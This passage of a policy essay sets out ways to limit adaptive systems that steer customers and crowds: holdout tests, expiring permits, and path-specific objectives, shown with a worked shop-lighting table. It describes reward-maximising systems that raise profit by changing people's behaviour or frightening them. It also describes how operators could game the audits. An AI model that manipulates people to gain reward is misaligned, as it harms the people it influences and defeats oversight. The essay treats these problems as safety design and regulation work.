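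Mandatory holdouts would require large operators to keep some sites at neutral settings and publish how results there differ from those at other sites. If a chain kept a tenth of its sites neutral, it would lose about a tenth of what the system gains, or £730,000 a year in sales in the example above. If the system had no effect, the holdout would cost almost nothing and would show the chain that it could stop paying for the system.

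Lawmakers would have to specify the test's design. With 100 neutral sites out of 1,000 for eight weeks, a chain would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a 1% effect, so it could truthfully publish "no significant difference". Rotating the neutral weeks among 800 sites would make the test sensitive enough. An operator could also make the difference disappear by freezing the settings the system has already learned and calling them neutral. The authority, or an auditor the operator does not choose, should therefore pick the neutral settings. A single café can't produce a useful result in any reasonable time and should be exempt.

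Permission to run a system could also expire, say after a year. To renew it, the operator would have to publish the system's results and delete what it had learned. This would suit systems that a city installs for a particular problem and then forgets to remove. It would do less to restrain a large chain, which could relearn the better of two playlists within a month, though a single shop might never manage it. The operator could also copy the learned settings into a fixed timetable before the deadline, so the rule would need to cover those settings too.

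### Training a system to ignore gains made by changing people

Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a technical limit in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). The designer first marks some things, such as a person's political opinions, as "delicate", meaning the system should not use them as a means to its goal. The designer then trains the system on only the part of its reward that does not depend on changing them.

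Suppose a shop's system controls the lights and its reward is the shop's profit, including savings on electricity. The designer treats customers' behaviour as delicate. The two objectives are:

Ordinary objective = average reward, given the new setting and how customers behave under it

Path-specific objective = average reward, given the new setting and how customers would have behaved under a baseline setting

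The table shows daily results compared with normal lighting, which is the baseline.

| Lighting | Energy saved | Extra profit from changes in customers' behaviour | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmer | £30 | £0 | £30 | £30 |
| Brighter | −£10 | £60 | £50 | −£10 |

The system chooses brighter lights under the ordinary objective because customers then buy more. Under the path-specific objective, it gets no credit for those purchases, so it chooses dimmer lights.

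The method suits systems that have a legitimate way to do their job without changing people. A system that picks music only to raise sales would have nothing to learn under it, because all of its reward comes from customers' behaviour and every playlist would score the same. Requiring a path-specific objective for such a system would therefore amount to forbidding its goal.

The designer has to decide what counts as delicate, which is partly an ethical choice. A station system whose job is to spread passengers along the platform can't treat their positions as delicate, but it could treat their fear as delicate. It would then gain nothing from frightening them into moving.

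The method also needs a good estimate of how people would behave at the baseline. If the operator had already been steering them for years, its records might not contain a neutral baseline, and it could exploit this by choosing a baseline that already includes its influence. An auditor could use the retraining test to check for hidden reliance on customers' reactions.

A path-specific objective removes the incentive to change people, but the system may still change them by accident. The objective ignores losses as well as gains. If dimmer lights drove customers away and cost the shop £100 a day, the system would still score the dimming at £30. It would also ignore customers tripping in the dark unless the designer added a separate rule on minimum brightness.

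### Keeping the useful systems

Badly drafted limits would also catch systems that most people want. Heating and cooling must respond to the number of people in a building, so a weekly speed limit would make them useless. They need an exemption based on their inputs and goal, but also a permitted temperature range, because a system rewarded only for saving energy could leave elderly visitors too cold. Customers' votes are a suitable input for a comfort system if it also tracks how many people leave.

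Crowd control has a stronger claim to an exemption because a crush can kill people within minutes. The operator should still have to record where the people go. A system that clears a platform by filling the stairs only moves the danger, and its reward would not account for crowding on the stairs unless somebody added that.

Evacuation needs fast automatic control, but emergencies are too rare for a system to learn much from real crowds. Engineers have to rely on drills and simulations, so a ban on experimenting with people without their knowledge would do little harm here. The evidence on pedestrians also doesn't suggest that hidden methods work better than visible signs. In an emergency, an operator can also tell people where to go, and they have good reason to listen.
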